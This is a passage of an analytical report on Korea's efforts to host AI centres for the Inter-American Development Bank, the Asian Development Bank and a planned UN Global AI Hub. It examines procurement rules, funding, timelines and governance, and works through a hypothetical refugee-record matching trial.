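The two aims can fit together. The IDB signed a memorandum with Jeju, a Korean island province that depends largely on tourism, to explore using AI and data analysis to manage visitors in Latin America and the Caribbean. A Caribbean government could learn from Jeju's officials without buying anything Korean. IDB Invest runs a Korean-backed programme that introduces managers of Latin American farm businesses to Korean developers of AI, drones and sensors. If a visit goes well, a sale is the natural result, and the farm business also benefits if the product suits its land and budget. Both kinds of work began without a hub, but permanent staff in Korea could do more of it and follow up after visitors go home.

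The location favours the Korean side, however. Seoul is 14 hours ahead of Bogotá, and a Colombian ministry that wants advice on AI can call the IDB's office in its own city, where staff know Colombian law and speak Spanish. Unlike the bank's other offices, a Korean office is close to Korean companies, agencies and researchers. The hub will therefore probably spend much of its time finding Korean partners for projects that start elsewhere, although its founding documents refer to innovation in both regions.

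This need not be a problem for the IDB, which openly promotes such business. Through its BID for the Americas programme, it tries to interest companies from its non-borrowing members, including Korea, in the projects it finances. The IDB Group launched the programme in Korea at the October 2025 summit, where it held sessions on how Korean companies can supply goods and services for these projects. The summit also included more than 550 one-to-one business meetings. The bank has good reason to show its richer members some return if it wants money from them, and borrowers may benefit from having more bidders.

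Procurement rules limit how much the hub could help Korean companies. Governments that buy with IDB loans normally have to hold tenders, as the World Bank's borrowers do. Korean companies have been able to bid since Korea joined the IDB in 2005, so a hub would give them no new right. Its advisers could still steer a project towards Korean products early on, as in Songdo. The IDB could reduce this risk by having staff outside the hub review the specifications, but it has not published any rules for the hub's work.

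A company with a loan from IDB Invest usually has more freedom to choose its suppliers than a ministry does, so the joint facility with the Export-Import Bank may be a more direct route to sales than the hub. Part of the Korean bank's job is to support Korean business abroad, and a company in Peru may well find it easier to get the bank's money if the project includes Korean equipment.

Grants can be tied, meaning the recipient must spend them on goods or services from the donor country. Tying tends to raise prices because it excludes cheaper suppliers. Korea and other donors have agreed, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, to limit the practice. But the agreement mainly covers the poorest countries, which leaves out most of Latin America, and it doesn't cover stand-alone technical advice. A hub would mostly provide advice, so Korea could reserve some of the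 hub's grants for Korean experts without breaking the agreement. Nothing published about the package shows that Korea has done so. The terms of the new $20 million would show whether it has.

Korean companies have room to grow in Latin America and the Caribbean. Korea supplies 4.4% of the information and communication technology goods that the region imports and 0.9% of the services, according to *Two Decades, One Partnership* (Mesquita Moreira, Volpe Martincus et al., 2025), a background study for the summit. The services share matters more here because most AI products are delivered as services. If Korean companies sell so little because buyers in the region don't know them, an office that makes introductions could help a lot.

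Mesquita Moreira and colleagues count poor information among the obstacles but put more weight on trade barriers. Technology goods face an average tariff of 4% on both sides. Korea and Latin America also restrict digital services more than the world average. Some of these restrictions limit the movement of data across borders, which can stop a Korean company from running a Brazilian hospital's AI system on servers in Korea. Korea has free trade agreements with Chile, Peru, Colombia and five Central American countries, but none with Brazil, Mexico or Argentina, the region's largest economies. An IDB office in Korea can't negotiate trade agreements, and a good agreement with Brazil on data and services would probably be worth more to a Korean software company than the hub.

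## The Asian Development Bank's AI centre

Korea matters far more to the ADB than to the IDB. It was a founding member in 1966 and holds about 5% of the shares, and the bank's headquarters in Manila are only one time zone away from Seoul. Korea and the bank had already set up a technology office together, and the time that took is a rough guide to how long a new one might take.

On 3 May 2026, Koo signed a memorandum of understanding with the bank for a Center for AI Innovation and Development (CAID) in Korea. The signing took place during the ADB's annual meeting in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Koo Yooncheol Signs MOU with ADB to Establish AI Innovation Center* (2026). The bank's president at the time was Masato Kanda, although the article names Masatsugu Asakawa, who had left the post in February 2025. The Korea Times' *Korea Eximbank sets up $500 mil. critical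 minerals supply chain alliance* (2026) shows Kanda at another signing in Samarkand on the same day.

In April, Koo counted the ADB among the institutions that had agreed. This memorandum was signed a few weeks later, and neither side appears to have announced an earlier signed text. Officials usually finish the wording of a memorandum before their superiors meet to sign it, so the bank had probably accepted the idea by mid-April. "Agreed" was a fair description of the talks, though the bank had not yet committed itself in writing.

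Asia Business Daily's account of the memorandum gives the centre's two tasks and host country, but no budget, city, staff number or opening date. Koo also asked the ADB to take part in the separate Global AI Hub. Kanda supported the idea, and the bank joined the declaration on that hub later in May.

### How a loan could pass through the centre

CAID's first task is to build AI into the projects that the ADB finances in developing countries, and its second is to help those countries improve their own AI capabilities. The second task most obviously means training officials, but its wording could also include universities or small companies.

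The two sides have not published a procedure for either task, but the ADB's usual loan preparation shows where the centre could fit in. Suppose a city water company in Laos loses a large share of its water to leaks and wants a loan for new pipes. The ADB's water specialists and the government first write a short concept for the project. This is the best time for CAID to get involved, because the design can still change. Its staff could ask whether the company could replace fewer pipes if it used software that predicts bursts from pressure sensor readings.

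The next step would be a trial in one district, funded by a grant, much as the Songdo centre plans to do for World Bank loans. The ADB calls this kind of help technical assistance. The trial would have to show whether the company has a reliable map of its pipes, whether the sensors survive the rainy season, and whether the software finds more leaks than a crew with listening equipment. If the software does find more, the project team writes it and the sensors into the design before the bank's board approves the loan. Otherwise, the loan can go ahead without the software.

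The second task matters at this point too. The company's engineers must decide which of the software's warnings to act on, and its lawyers need a contract that lets it keep its data and change suppliers. If they are trained only after the system is running, the supplier may be the only one who understands it. CAID would do more good by training the people who work on its own projects than by running general courses open to anyone.

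The ADB was already using AI in its projects before the memorandum. *Harnessing AI to Promote High-Quality Development* (Zhan 2025), a set of slides by an alternate member of the bank's board, ranks infrastructure ahead of other sectors in adopting it. The number of ADB projects that use AI will therefore be a poor measure of what CAID has added. Better evidence would be the bank's teams starting to use AI in health or education projects, where they have less experience with it, or dropping it after a poor trial.

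In June 2026 the bank also announced a digital strategy to help countries use AI while protecting people at risk from it (ADB, 2026). Its project teams will therefore have reasons to ask for help with AI whether or not Korea pays for a centre.

Some of the training had also started. In February 2026, senior ADB managers toured cities and industrial sites in and around Seoul to see Korean digital and AI systems in use, according to Digital Today's *ADB officials tour South Korea digital AI innovation sites*. In April, the bank and Korea's science ministry held a workshop in Manila to tell Asian policymakers how Korea had developed its AI industry. Vice-ministers from the Philippines attended, and the speakers included NC AI, a Korean company that sells AI to industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *NC AI Presents AX Vision*.

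This audience was made up of possible customers for NC AI. If CAID takes over such workshops, it could also invite a government that regrets buying an AI system.

### The climate hub that came first

The earlier office is the ADB–Korea Climate Technology Hub, or K-Hub, in Seoul. Choo Kyung-ho, then Korea's finance minister, and Asakawa signed its memorandum in Songdo on 3 May 2023, three years to the day before the one for CAID. According to Asia Business Daily's *Korea and ADB Establish Climate Network Hub in Seoul*, they expected it to open as early as 2024, with staff from the Korean government and the bank. They wanted it to be the bank's think tank on climate change and to design and carry out climate projects.

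A year later, the two sides were still working on the legal agreement and the office, according to ADB slides from about that time. The slides are reprinted in the *Innovation Forum Program Book* (2025), a collection from APCTT, a UN centre for technology transfer. The bank had finalised a memorandum with Seoul's city government and was discussing a lease. It was also negotiating a host country agreement with Korea, which the two sides hoped to sign in May 2024 and which the National Assembly would then have to ratify. They aimed to open the office in the second half of 2024.

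It is unclear whether the office opened on schedule. Hutchinson's (2026) July slides, *ADB-Korea Climate Technology Hub*, give no opening date. The earliest dated item in them is a September 2025 study of Korea's public-private partnerships, so the K-Hub was producing work no later than 28 months after its memorandum. If the office did open on schedule, it opened 14 to 20 months after the memorandum.

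| | K-Hub | CAID |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | 3 May 2023 | 3 May 2026 |
| City named at the signing | Seoul | None |
| Opening expected at the signing | As early as 2024 | No date given |
| Known progress | Lease and host country agreement under discussion after about a year | Trust fund agreement after six months |
| First dated work | September 2025 or earlier | None reported by early December 2026 |

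At the same pace, CAID would be operating between July 2027 and September 2028. It could start sooner, because the K-Hub's legal arrangements may already cover other ADB staff in Korea, or need only a short amendment, and CAID could begin with a few desks in the K-Hub's office. But that office may not help much if the government wants CAID next to the other banks' AI centres, as Lee Hyoung-il's plan suggests.

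By July 2026 the K-Hub had produced 39 publications, by Hutchinson's count, including one on how Korea regrew its forests. Its online platform for introducing companies to each other includes more than 200 Korean climate technology companies and over 700 from 19 countries in Asia and the Pacific. The hub planned to add an AI search tool in September that would score possible partners on criteria such as location, technology and financing.

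The hub had also shown the technology of more than 340 Korean suppliers, by Hutchinson's count. That count looks imprecise, because the list behind it includes the American companies Watershed and Persefoni and the British companies Sylvera and BeZero, and it has Samsung under three different headings. More seriously, Hutchinson doesn't report how many introductions led to a contract, or how many ADB loans turned out differently because of the hub. It may be too soon for many of either. Even so, the K-Hub's record so far is mostly publications, events and introductions, which are much easier to produce than a change in the design of a loan.

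Two of Hutchinson's examples come closer to what CAID is meant to do. One is a digital twin of the Pasig River in Manila, a computer model on which planners can test ways to reduce plastic waste before they spend money on the real river. Hutchinson lists it among the K-Hub's achievements, though a Japanese government fund at the ADB supported it. The other is a competition for technology to help Central Asia and its neighbours cope with climate change. The organisers chose ten finalists from 71 entrants, and three Korean winners were invited to present their work in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, in April 2026. A similar competition could also help CAID find products from outside Korea, if it advertises widely and the judges don't favour Korean entrants.

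The K-Hub's pilots can be modest. Hutchinson's slides advertise up to $450,000 for a trial of cheap laundry services, with applications due by the end of August 2026. Laundry is relevant to a climate technology office because it uses water and energy, and it also takes a lot of time in homes without a machine. CAID might do well to look for similarly ordinary problems, because a trial can show within months whether people use the result.

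The two offices will also overlap. Hutchinson lists "digital & AI tools" first among the K-Hub's areas of focus. Only 9% of the companies the K-Hub has worked with fall under digital and data systems, but AI companies appear in other groups too. Lunit and VUNO, for example, which make software that reads medical images, are in the health group. A ministry that wants AI to forecast floods could go to either office. The ADB could give all AI work to CAID and leave the K-Hub with the rest of climate technology, or run the two as a single office under both names. Deciding before CAID hires its staff would save money.

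### Minerals, money and a change of minister

AI is only one of the things Korea wants to work on with the ADB, and perhaps not the most urgent. On the day of the CAID memorandum, the Export-Import Bank of Korea and the ADB set up a joint platform to secure supplies of critical minerals, the metals that battery and chip makers depend on. The Korea Times puts the platform at $500 million. Koo's statement to the annual meeting the next day also put supply chains first, followed by green technology and then AI, which he called "the main driver of innovation and productivity growth", according to Report's *S. Korea advocates for scaling up investments in AI, green technologies* (2026). In that account, Koo did not mention the new centre.

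Kanda visited Seoul on 14 September. Koo proposed working together on minerals in Central Asia, and the two agreed to turn their cooperation on minerals, AI and energy into specific projects (김, 2026, *구윤철, ADB에 중앙아시아 광물 협력 제안…"우즈벡 공급망 함께"*). President Lee, who also met Kanda that day, said Korea's AI capabilities and the bank's development experience could together achieve "meaningful results" (IANS, 2026, *Lee, ADB chief agree to boost cooperation on critical minerals, AI*).

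Koo, who had started the project, left office later that month. Lee Hyoung-il took over and met the ADB's president in Bangkok in October, during his first big round of international meetings in the post, according to 정 (2026) in *이형일 "G20, 공급망회복력 높이고 AI 투자해야"…G7선 글로벌불균형 완화 강조*. Less than four weeks later, Korea and the ADB signed the trust fund agreement for CAID during their annual high-level talks at the Export-Import Bank in Seoul, as 오 reports.

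The cost of running the centre affects how much of the new fund is left for projects. Early Warning System's *ADB-Korea Climate Technology Hub*, an entry in a database that tracks development banks' projects, lists a proposed grant of $5 million to set up and run the K-Hub. If CAID costs about the same, most of a large fund could go to trials and training. A small fund might cover little beyond rent and salaries, and the centre would then need money from other donors or the ADB's own budget for the water company's trial.

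Korea already pays for digital work at the ADB through an older fund, which it set up in 2006 as the only donor. Associated Press of Pakistan's *Agreement signed to establish Climate Tech Hub in Seoul* calls it the e-Asia and Knowledge Partnership Fund. Choo told the bank's annual meeting that it was the ADB's only fund for information and communication technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Choo Kyung-ho*. On the day of the K-Hub memorandum in 2023, he pledged $100 million to the fund for 2023 to 2028, or nearly $17 million a year. Asia Business Daily lists three smaller pledges from the same day, totalling $9 million, for start-ups, small businesses and the preparation of infrastructure projects.

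That fund is meant to support digital work and share knowledge, so it could have paid for much of what CAID is supposed to do. As at the World Bank, the new money may partly replace the old. The 2023 pledge runs until 2028, about when CAID might be starting, and Korea's decision on renewing it will show whether the ADB's borrowers are getting more help than before.

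## The Global AI Hub planned with UN agencies

The letter of intent of 17 March 2026 was for a single Global AI Hub that six UN agencies would share. The signatories were the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Food Programme (WFP), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the International Organization for Migration (IOM). Koo's April statement listed the six agencies alongside the ADB and the IDB as institutions that had agreed to follow the World Bank's example, which could be misread as meaning six separate offices.

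The letter doesn't rule out giving each agency its own desk or even its own floor. Diplomacy Beyond reports that the letter is not binding and leaves governance, structure and funding to later talks. A joint centre is harder to set up than six separate offices, which could open one by one, each under its own head. Someone has to run a joint centre, and no agency can give orders to the others.

Prime Minister Kim Min-seok held the first meeting of a government task force on 10 March, a week before the signing. The task force was to create a platform for coordinating AI matters across UN agencies and bring the platform's headquarters to Korea, according to MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026). At the time, the prime minister's office spoke of sharing AI infrastructure and running joint projects. In Geneva, Kim met the heads of the ILO, the IOM and the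 WHO, who all expressed support. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice-minister of science, signed for Korea.

The day after the signing, Kim described the hub more mildly in a phone call that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, had requested. Kim called it an international programme to advance discussions on technology, rules and education, according to ANKASAM's *PM discusses AI hub cooperation with Swiss president*. Hosting discussions is quite different from hosting shared computing. Kim may simply have been tactful, since Switzerland has more to lose than any other country if UN work on AI moves away from Geneva.

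### Nine agencies in May

On 21 May the government held a ceremony at the Grand Hyatt in Seoul to declare a vision for the hub. Three more organisations took part: the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN's refugee agency (UNHCR) and its children's fund (UNICEF). Korea wanted the hub to work on the climate and on refugees, but none of the first six agencies works mainly on the environment. The IOM deals with migration in general, while UNHCR has the legal mandate to protect refugees.

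Five development banks also joined, including the World Bank, the ADB and the IDB. The joint statement's vision was "AI for all, AI to solve global challenges". According to Digital Today, the government, the agencies and the banks intended to draw up a phased implementation plan in working groups. The newspaper's account of the ceremony gives no opening date, site or budget.

UNEP, UNHCR and UNICEF joined the statement but appear not to have signed letters of intent. Asia Business Daily still counted six letters a week later. Neither the statement nor the letters oblige anyone to open an office, but each letter has a named signatory at the agency whom Korea can ask about the next step.

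A photo caption in 박 (2026), *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화*, an article in the newspaper Electronic Times, lists the heads of four organisations at the ceremony: Gilbert Houngbo of the ILO, Amy Pope of the IOM, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the ITU and Alexander De Croo of UNDP. UNHCR and UNICEF sent deputy heads, WFP an assistant executive director and UNEP a director. The caption lists nobody from the WHO, whose annual assembly usually meets in Geneva in May. Four agency heads is a strong turnout for a hotel ceremony for a planned office, and suggests the agencies took it seriously, though some had other business in Seoul. Houngbo, for example, also met the president and the labour minister.

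Many people then spoke as if the hub had opened. The ITU's page on the event is titled "Launch of the Global AI Hub", and Houngbo congratulated President Lee on the launch the next day. Asia Business Daily wrote that Korea had beaten six other countries to the hub. In July, Kim Dong-hwan, a supporter of the project who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, wrote only that Korea's chances of hosting it had grown. His description was more accurate, because Korea was the only country with a signed letter and a joint statement for this hub but still had no agreement that would bring UN employees to work there.

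### What the hub would do with a refugee's record

The May statement gives the hub three functions. It would help developing countries adopt AI through policy advice and technical standards, set up ways for agencies and countries to share data and models, and develop tools and test them in the field. A hypothetical example shows how much these functions would depend on one another, though Digital Today lists them separately. The hub has not announced any actual projects.

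If 50,000 people flee across a border within a few weeks, UNHCR registers them, WFP needs a list of whom to feed, the IOM arranges buses and UNICEF looks for children who have lost their parents. One woman may be on these lists under three spellings of her name because each clerk wrote down what he heard. Some people also register twice on purpose to get a second ration. Software that compares names, ages and home villages could find likely duplicates much faster than clerks can.

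Before anyone uses the software, the agencies have to agree on policies and standards. They might decide that it can flag two records as a possible match, but only a person can merge them or stop a ration. They would also need a common way to record names and dates, including for people who know only the year of their birth. The ITU has long experience in getting governments and companies to agree on technical formats, though its standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

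The software also has to learn which spellings tend to belong to the same name. For a small language, each agency may have too few examples on its own, which is the reason to share data, but sharing is also the most dangerous part of the plan. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that UNHCR had collected data on Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh without their informed consent, and that Bangladesh had passed the data to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled. UNHCR disputed the account. A safer method is for each agency to train the software on its own servers and share only the resulting model. The model would still need checking, because a model can sometimes reveal parts of the data it was trained on.

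Then comes the trial in a camp. Say that 1,000 of the 50,000 records are duplicates, and that the software finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

correct flags = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

false flags = 49,000 × 0.01 = 490

share of flags that are false = 490 ÷ (950 + 490) ≈ 34%

Even with an error rate of 1%, about a third of the people under suspicion would have done nothing wrong. The trial would have to test whether clerks catch those 490 cases or just click "confirm" when they are tired. If they just click "confirm", the agencies will have to change the rules, for instance by requiring a second clerk or a stricter threshold for a match.

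Korea's negotiators proposed to do this in two stages, according to Asia Business Daily. The UN would first build a joint AI platform with its own specialists, and each agency would then apply AI to its own projects. In the example, a team in Korea would build and maintain the matching software, while UNHCR would run the trial in the camp. This division of work is sensible because the software is the part that agencies can share. Building the platform first is riskier, because a team that spends two years on it before visiting a camp may build something that nobody there needs. At least one agency should probably start a trial during the first stage.

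Much of the field work would have to take place outside Korea. Incheon, one of the cities that want the hub, plans to offer its airport and port as trial sites. These would be useful for testing WFP's logistics software, but not for checking whether a matching tool works in a camp with a weak internet connection.

### How the banks would take over

UN agencies are often good at starting projects but lack the money to continue them. WFP and UNHCR rely almost entirely on voluntary contributions, so a successful trial can end because the donor's grant runs out. Development banks have far more money to lend, but they deal mostly with ministries and may learn of a need in a clinic or camp much later than an agency that works there.

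At the May ceremony, Koo proposed linking the Global AI Hub to an "MDB AI Hub", meaning the development banks' centres in Korea. The Global AI Hub, which the international organisations would lead, would identify needs, then develop and test models. The MDB AI Hub would then finance the expansion of the projects in developing countries. This is Koo's best argument for putting the banks and the agencies in the same country, because each side would supply something the other lacks.

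In the refugee example, the handover could begin once the matching software has done well in the camp. The host government might then ask the World Bank for help with something similar to clean up its own register of people who receive cash benefits. The bank has a special fund of grants and cheap loans for poor countries that host refugees, and the Songdo centre could pay for a pilot in one province. If the pilot works, a larger loan could pay for the national system.

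This could go wrong in at least three ways. First, the government may not want the project, and the banks cannot lend for something merely because a UN agency has tested it. Second, many governments will not want to borrow for refugees at all. Third, if a company built the software for the trial, it will have a head start in the tender, much as a Korean supplier could after a pilot in Songdo. The hub could avoid the third problem by publishing the code and the test results, so that any company can offer to install and maintain the system.

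The most serious problem is that the banks' clients are governments, and refugees sometimes need protection from governments. UNHCR may have promised people that their records would be used only to protect and feed them. A state that takes over the software may also want the records. A good agreement between the hub and the banks would therefore let them share tools, but share personal data only if the people concerned had agreed.

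Koo's plan fits some agencies much better than others. The banks already have clients like a labour ministry that wants software to match jobseekers with vacancies, and the ILO could advise such a ministry on how to avoid discrimination. The WHO could similarly advise a health ministry that is a client of the banks. The plan fits emergency aid least well, because loans often take more than a year to prepare and the agencies can't wait that long.

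Neither the government nor the banks appear to have published a procedure for passing projects between the hubs. A joint list of tools and trial results could be an inexpensive first step. The Songdo centre already plans a collection of AI products for its project teams, the ADB's centre will need something similar, and the Global AI Hub could keep a third.

### Why the agencies are interested

In the ITU's *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026), Bogdan-Martin warns that unequal access to AI could widen inequality and calls initiatives like this one "essential to ensuring AI serves everyone, everywhere". She also met the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, on the day of the ceremony. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baekgang Hoon Discusses Expanding Cooperation with ITU Secretary-General* reports that they saw expanding internet access, narrowing the digital divide and making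 AI use safe and inclusive as key challenges. These are the ITU's usual concerns, and they explain why it would support such a hub but not why the hub would be in Korea.

On 21 May, Houngbo praised Korea's use of AI in its employment services and said it could serve as a model for developing countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Younghoon Proposes Expanded Labor Cooperation in AI Era* (2026). He planned to visit the Seoul Employment Center to see its AI interviews and other digital services. On 22 May, he told President Lee that the ILO was ready to take an active part in the hub, and in June he said he hoped the hub would deepen the ILO's cooperation with Korea, according to Herald Business' *Meeting held on sidelines of 114th ILO Conference in Geneva*.

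In his conversation with Lee, Houngbo also thanked Korea for its funding, noting that it was among the ILO's ten largest contributors. Lee replied that he hoped the ILO would keep this in mind and make good use of talented Koreans, and Houngbo said he completely agreed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Tells ILO Director-General*. Such requests are not improper, and most donors make them, but the exchange shows that jobs for Koreans were part of Korea's relationship with the ILO before the hub had any posts to fill.

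There is less information about the other agencies. The table combines their public positions with the areas where Breeze in Busan thought AI could help the six that signed in March. For UNEP, UNHCR and UNICEF, the last column gives their main field instead.

| Agency | Position on the hub by May 2026 | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | Signed the letter; head said it was ready to take part | Retraining and the effects of automation |
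| IOM | Signed the letter; head expressed support twice | Migration data and proof of identity |
| ITU | Signed the letter; head called such initiatives essential | Technical standards and networks |
| UNDP | Signed the letter; head promised cooperation | Public administration |
| WFP | Signed the letter; took part in the declaration | Logistics and food deliveries |
| WHO | Signed the letter; head expressed support | Health systems and checks on medical AI |
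| UNEP | Joined the declaration | Environment and climate |
| UNHCR | Joined the declaration | Protection of refugees |
| UNICEF | Joined the declaration | Children's health, education and safety |

Korean officials gave Asia Business Daily a simpler explanation. They said the agencies were competing with one another, had lost American funding and had no AI experts of their own, so they could not plan for AI, while Korea arrived with a plan already written. An unnamed senior UN official reportedly told the team of Cha Ji-ho, the ruling-party lawmaker who led much of the lobbying, that he had never seen the UN sign anything so quickly.

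The claim about experts must be exaggerated, as the ITU has run large AI conferences for years. But the shortage of money is real. Swissinfo's *Rival cities vie to ‘poach’ international organisations from Geneva*, a Financial Times article from 2026, describes agencies that cut jobs, froze hiring and looked for cheaper cities after the United States froze most of its foreign aid. The WHO proposed moving some headquarters work to Lyon, UNICEF was moving hundreds of posts to places such as Rome, and the ILO planned to move some staff to Turin. Such agencies will consider a government's offer of space and computing power.

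An agency that has just dismissed staff in Geneva will also be careful about costs, because it would find it hard to explain to its remaining employees or its member states why it is paying for new posts in Korea. The number of agencies that sent people would therefore depend heavily on how much Korea paid. The agencies' support in May seems to have been sincere, but they had to pay only for a few flights.

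### Legal form, data and staff

By the end of May, the government was negotiating with the UN over how many people the agencies would send and what share of the staff would be Korean. Little else about the hub's organisation is public, and much of it will depend on which legal form is chosen.

The simplest option would be a shared building. Each agency would send a few people, who would still work for that agency under its budget and rules and would meet for joint projects. Several agencies, including UNDP and UNHCR, already have offices in Korea and could start with those. This would be quick, but a project could stall whenever two agencies disagreed, because nobody would have the authority to decide.

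The agencies could also set up a joint programme with its own director and budget, and have one of them handle its contracts and employ its staff. The UN did this for HIV with UNAIDS, which began work in 1996 and relied on the WHO for its administration. A joint programme can act as one body, but the agencies would have to agree which of them would host it. The ITU knows the most about technology, and UNDP has the widest network of country offices.

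A new international organisation, with a treaty and member states, would be the most independent option and by far the slowest to set up. Korea does not seem to want one. 홍 (2026), in *류제명 "한국, 국제기구·은행·산학계 잇는 ‘글로벌 AI 허브’ 구축*, describes the hub as a platform that goes beyond the form of a single international organisation. The remaining options are the shared building, the joint programme, or a shared building that slowly becomes a joint programme.

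The Global AI Hub will also need a way to choose projects. At the World Bank's centre in Songdo, an internal committee of the bank chooses them, which gives the selection some independence from the centre's Korean donor. A comparable committee for the hub would need members from up to nine agencies, and perhaps from countries that would use the tools. Korea will presumably want a seat on it if it provides most of the funding. Korea could reasonably help set the general priorities while the agencies choose individual projects.

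Data may be the hardest point to settle. Each agency has its own rules on personal information, and a UN agency's files are normally immune from search by the host state. That protection could become unclear if the files are stored on a Korean company's servers next to commercial data, or if a Korean engineer who works for a ministry has access to them. Cha's office told Asia Business Daily that the agencies saw Korea as a place where they could share data safely without depending on the United States or China. This could be an advantage, but the agencies would need a contract to secure it, with rules on where the data is stored, who holds the encryption keys and what happens to everything if the hub closes.

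The share of Korean staff matters for similar reasons. Korean engineers would be easy to recruit and would know the local companies. But if most of the hub's staff are Korean and the government has seconded many of them, other countries will see it as a Korean agency that is part of the UN in name only. Neither side has published the figures under discussion.

### From the July briefing to "soon"

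In July, the ministries of science, finance and foreign affairs jointly explained the hub to diplomats from more than 60 countries, according to *정부, 주한 외교단에 '글로벌 AI 허브' 합동 브리핑…60여개국 참석* (이, 2026). Korea was negotiating the plan with the agencies, but foreign governments also matter because they sit on the agencies' boards. If the head of the WHO wants to send 20 people to Korea, for example, a few sceptical member states can make that difficult.

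Ryu repeated the effort on 7 October at a lunch for 24 ambassadors from 22 countries, including China, India and Sweden. He said that Korea would set up a hub to promote cooperation between international organisations, development banks, industry and universities. 홍 reports that the government was then working to establish an office for it in Korea. On 19 October, Bae told ministers at the World Bank's summit that the hub would launch soon. In a ZDNet Korea report on the speech, 박 lists nine international organisations and five development banks as participants, the same numbers as in May.

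"Soon" probably did not mean the full hub, which in May the government was aiming to launch in 2027. In late November, *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범* (김, 2026) described the planned hub as a campus with permanent staff from international organisations, and reported that Incheon expected the government to choose a site around February 2027. Bae could have meant the opening of a small temporary office or another ceremony, but as far as public reports show, neither had taken place by early December.

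The plans for a campus and a temporary office are compatible. A dozen people in rented rooms could start on shared rules and a first trial while the government builds the campus, which would be a better use of 2027 than waiting for the building.

Korea is also planning a separate Asia-Pacific AI hub, which stems from the October 2025 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Gyeongju, not from the letter signed in Geneva. *글로벌 이어 '아태 AI 허브'까지…韓, 세계 AI 거점 속도낸다* (박, 2026) reports that the government intended to start work on the hub's budget and possible changes to regulations in the second half of 2026. The two plans do share a history. According to Asia Business Daily, the success in Gyeongju gave Kim Woo-chang, the president's secretary for AI policy, the idea of also bringing the AI work of other international organisations to Korea.

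### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, both separate from Korea's hub. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. They serve in a personal capacity and do not make rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss how countries should govern AI. Its themes include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights and human oversight, according to the ITU.

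On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed Korea's UN ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, as one of two co-chairs for the next Dialogue, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). He is not Cha Ji-ho, the lawmaker who lobbied for the hub. The other co-chair is Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis. The meeting is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

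The two ambassadors will lead the preparations, which gives Korea some influence over the agenda but none over the agencies' decisions about the hub. The hub would not need a General Assembly vote unless the agencies chose a legal form that required one. It could still be useful to the Dialogue, where governments will discuss human oversight in general terms. If a trial at the hub found, for example, that clerks missed half of the software's mistakes, governments would have a specific result to discuss.

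Cha Ji-hoon's appointment as co-chair is a sign that Korea has some standing in UN discussions on AI, and Korean officials can fairly mention it when they promote the hub. They would be wise not to use the co-chair role itself to promote the hub, because a co-chair has to look impartial and several of the participating countries would like to host UN offices themselves.

### Does the UN need another AI hub?

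Geneva has had a UN AI hub since the summer of 2025. The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides technology to UN bodies, describes the hub in *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment* (2025). The hub offers advice, shared software, custom-made tools and training. It also has a sandbox, a secure environment where agencies can try out AI systems and reuse each other's data and models. Anusha Dandapani, who leads the hub, said one of its aims was to avoid duplication.

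The ITU leads AI for Good, a Geneva-based programme and annual summit. It works closely with more than 40 UN institutions, according to Digital Watch's record of a panel discussion on digital governance in Geneva. UNDP also supports an AI hub in Rome, which works with companies on development projects. A government that wanted the UN's help with AI could already be unsure which body to contact.

Swiss officials told the Financial Times that about 20 countries were trying to lure organisations away from Geneva, and one official called it "blatant poaching". The article does not name Korea among those countries. The officials argue that moving saves less than it seems to, because the new host has to recreate conference halls, support services and diplomatic contacts. They also argue that the agencies work better when they are close together. They have an interest in saying so, but the point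 about closeness is hard to dismiss. A hub in Korea would bring some staff of nine agencies closer to each other but take them further from their own headquarters. A 9 a.m. meeting in Geneva would start at 4 or 5 p.m. in Seoul, depending on the season.

Singh (2025), in a study based partly on interviews, found that global governance of AI was fragmented and that the UN lacked the technical capacity and political coherence to lead it, and concluded that Geneva's strategic importance was declining. If this is right, a hub that builds and tests things could help fill the UN's technical gap, but adding another location could scatter its work on AI further.

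The best reply to the complaint about overlap came from Breeze in Busan in March. It argued that Korea should take on applied work such as training and trials, which had no established center yet, rather than try to replace Geneva, which already had the meetings and the diplomats. The ITU's participation supports this argument. The ITU runs AI for Good and would be among the first to suffer from a rival, yet it signed the letter and sent its head to Seoul. It may also have wanted a say in a project that was going ahead anyway.

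UNICC's hub and the Korean one are meant for different users. UNICC helps UN organisations use AI in their own work, while the Korean hub is supposed to help developing countries as well. Their users would differ for policy advice and most field trials, but the two hubs would offer UN agencies nearly the same shared data and models. Korea could let UNICC provide these, or pay for more computing in UNICC's existing sandbox. It could then spend the rest of the money on trials, though it would get less credit for this than for a platform of its own.

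Critics also worry about the host's influence. Breeze in Busan points out that Korea is not neutral in the way Switzerland is, because it is a military ally of the United States and a major maker of the chips that Washington and Beijing are fighting over. It argues that a host can be involved in such conflicts as long as it is predictable, respects the law and keeps its short-term interests out of the institution's work. This seems right, since the UN has its headquarters in New York even though the United States is not neutral.

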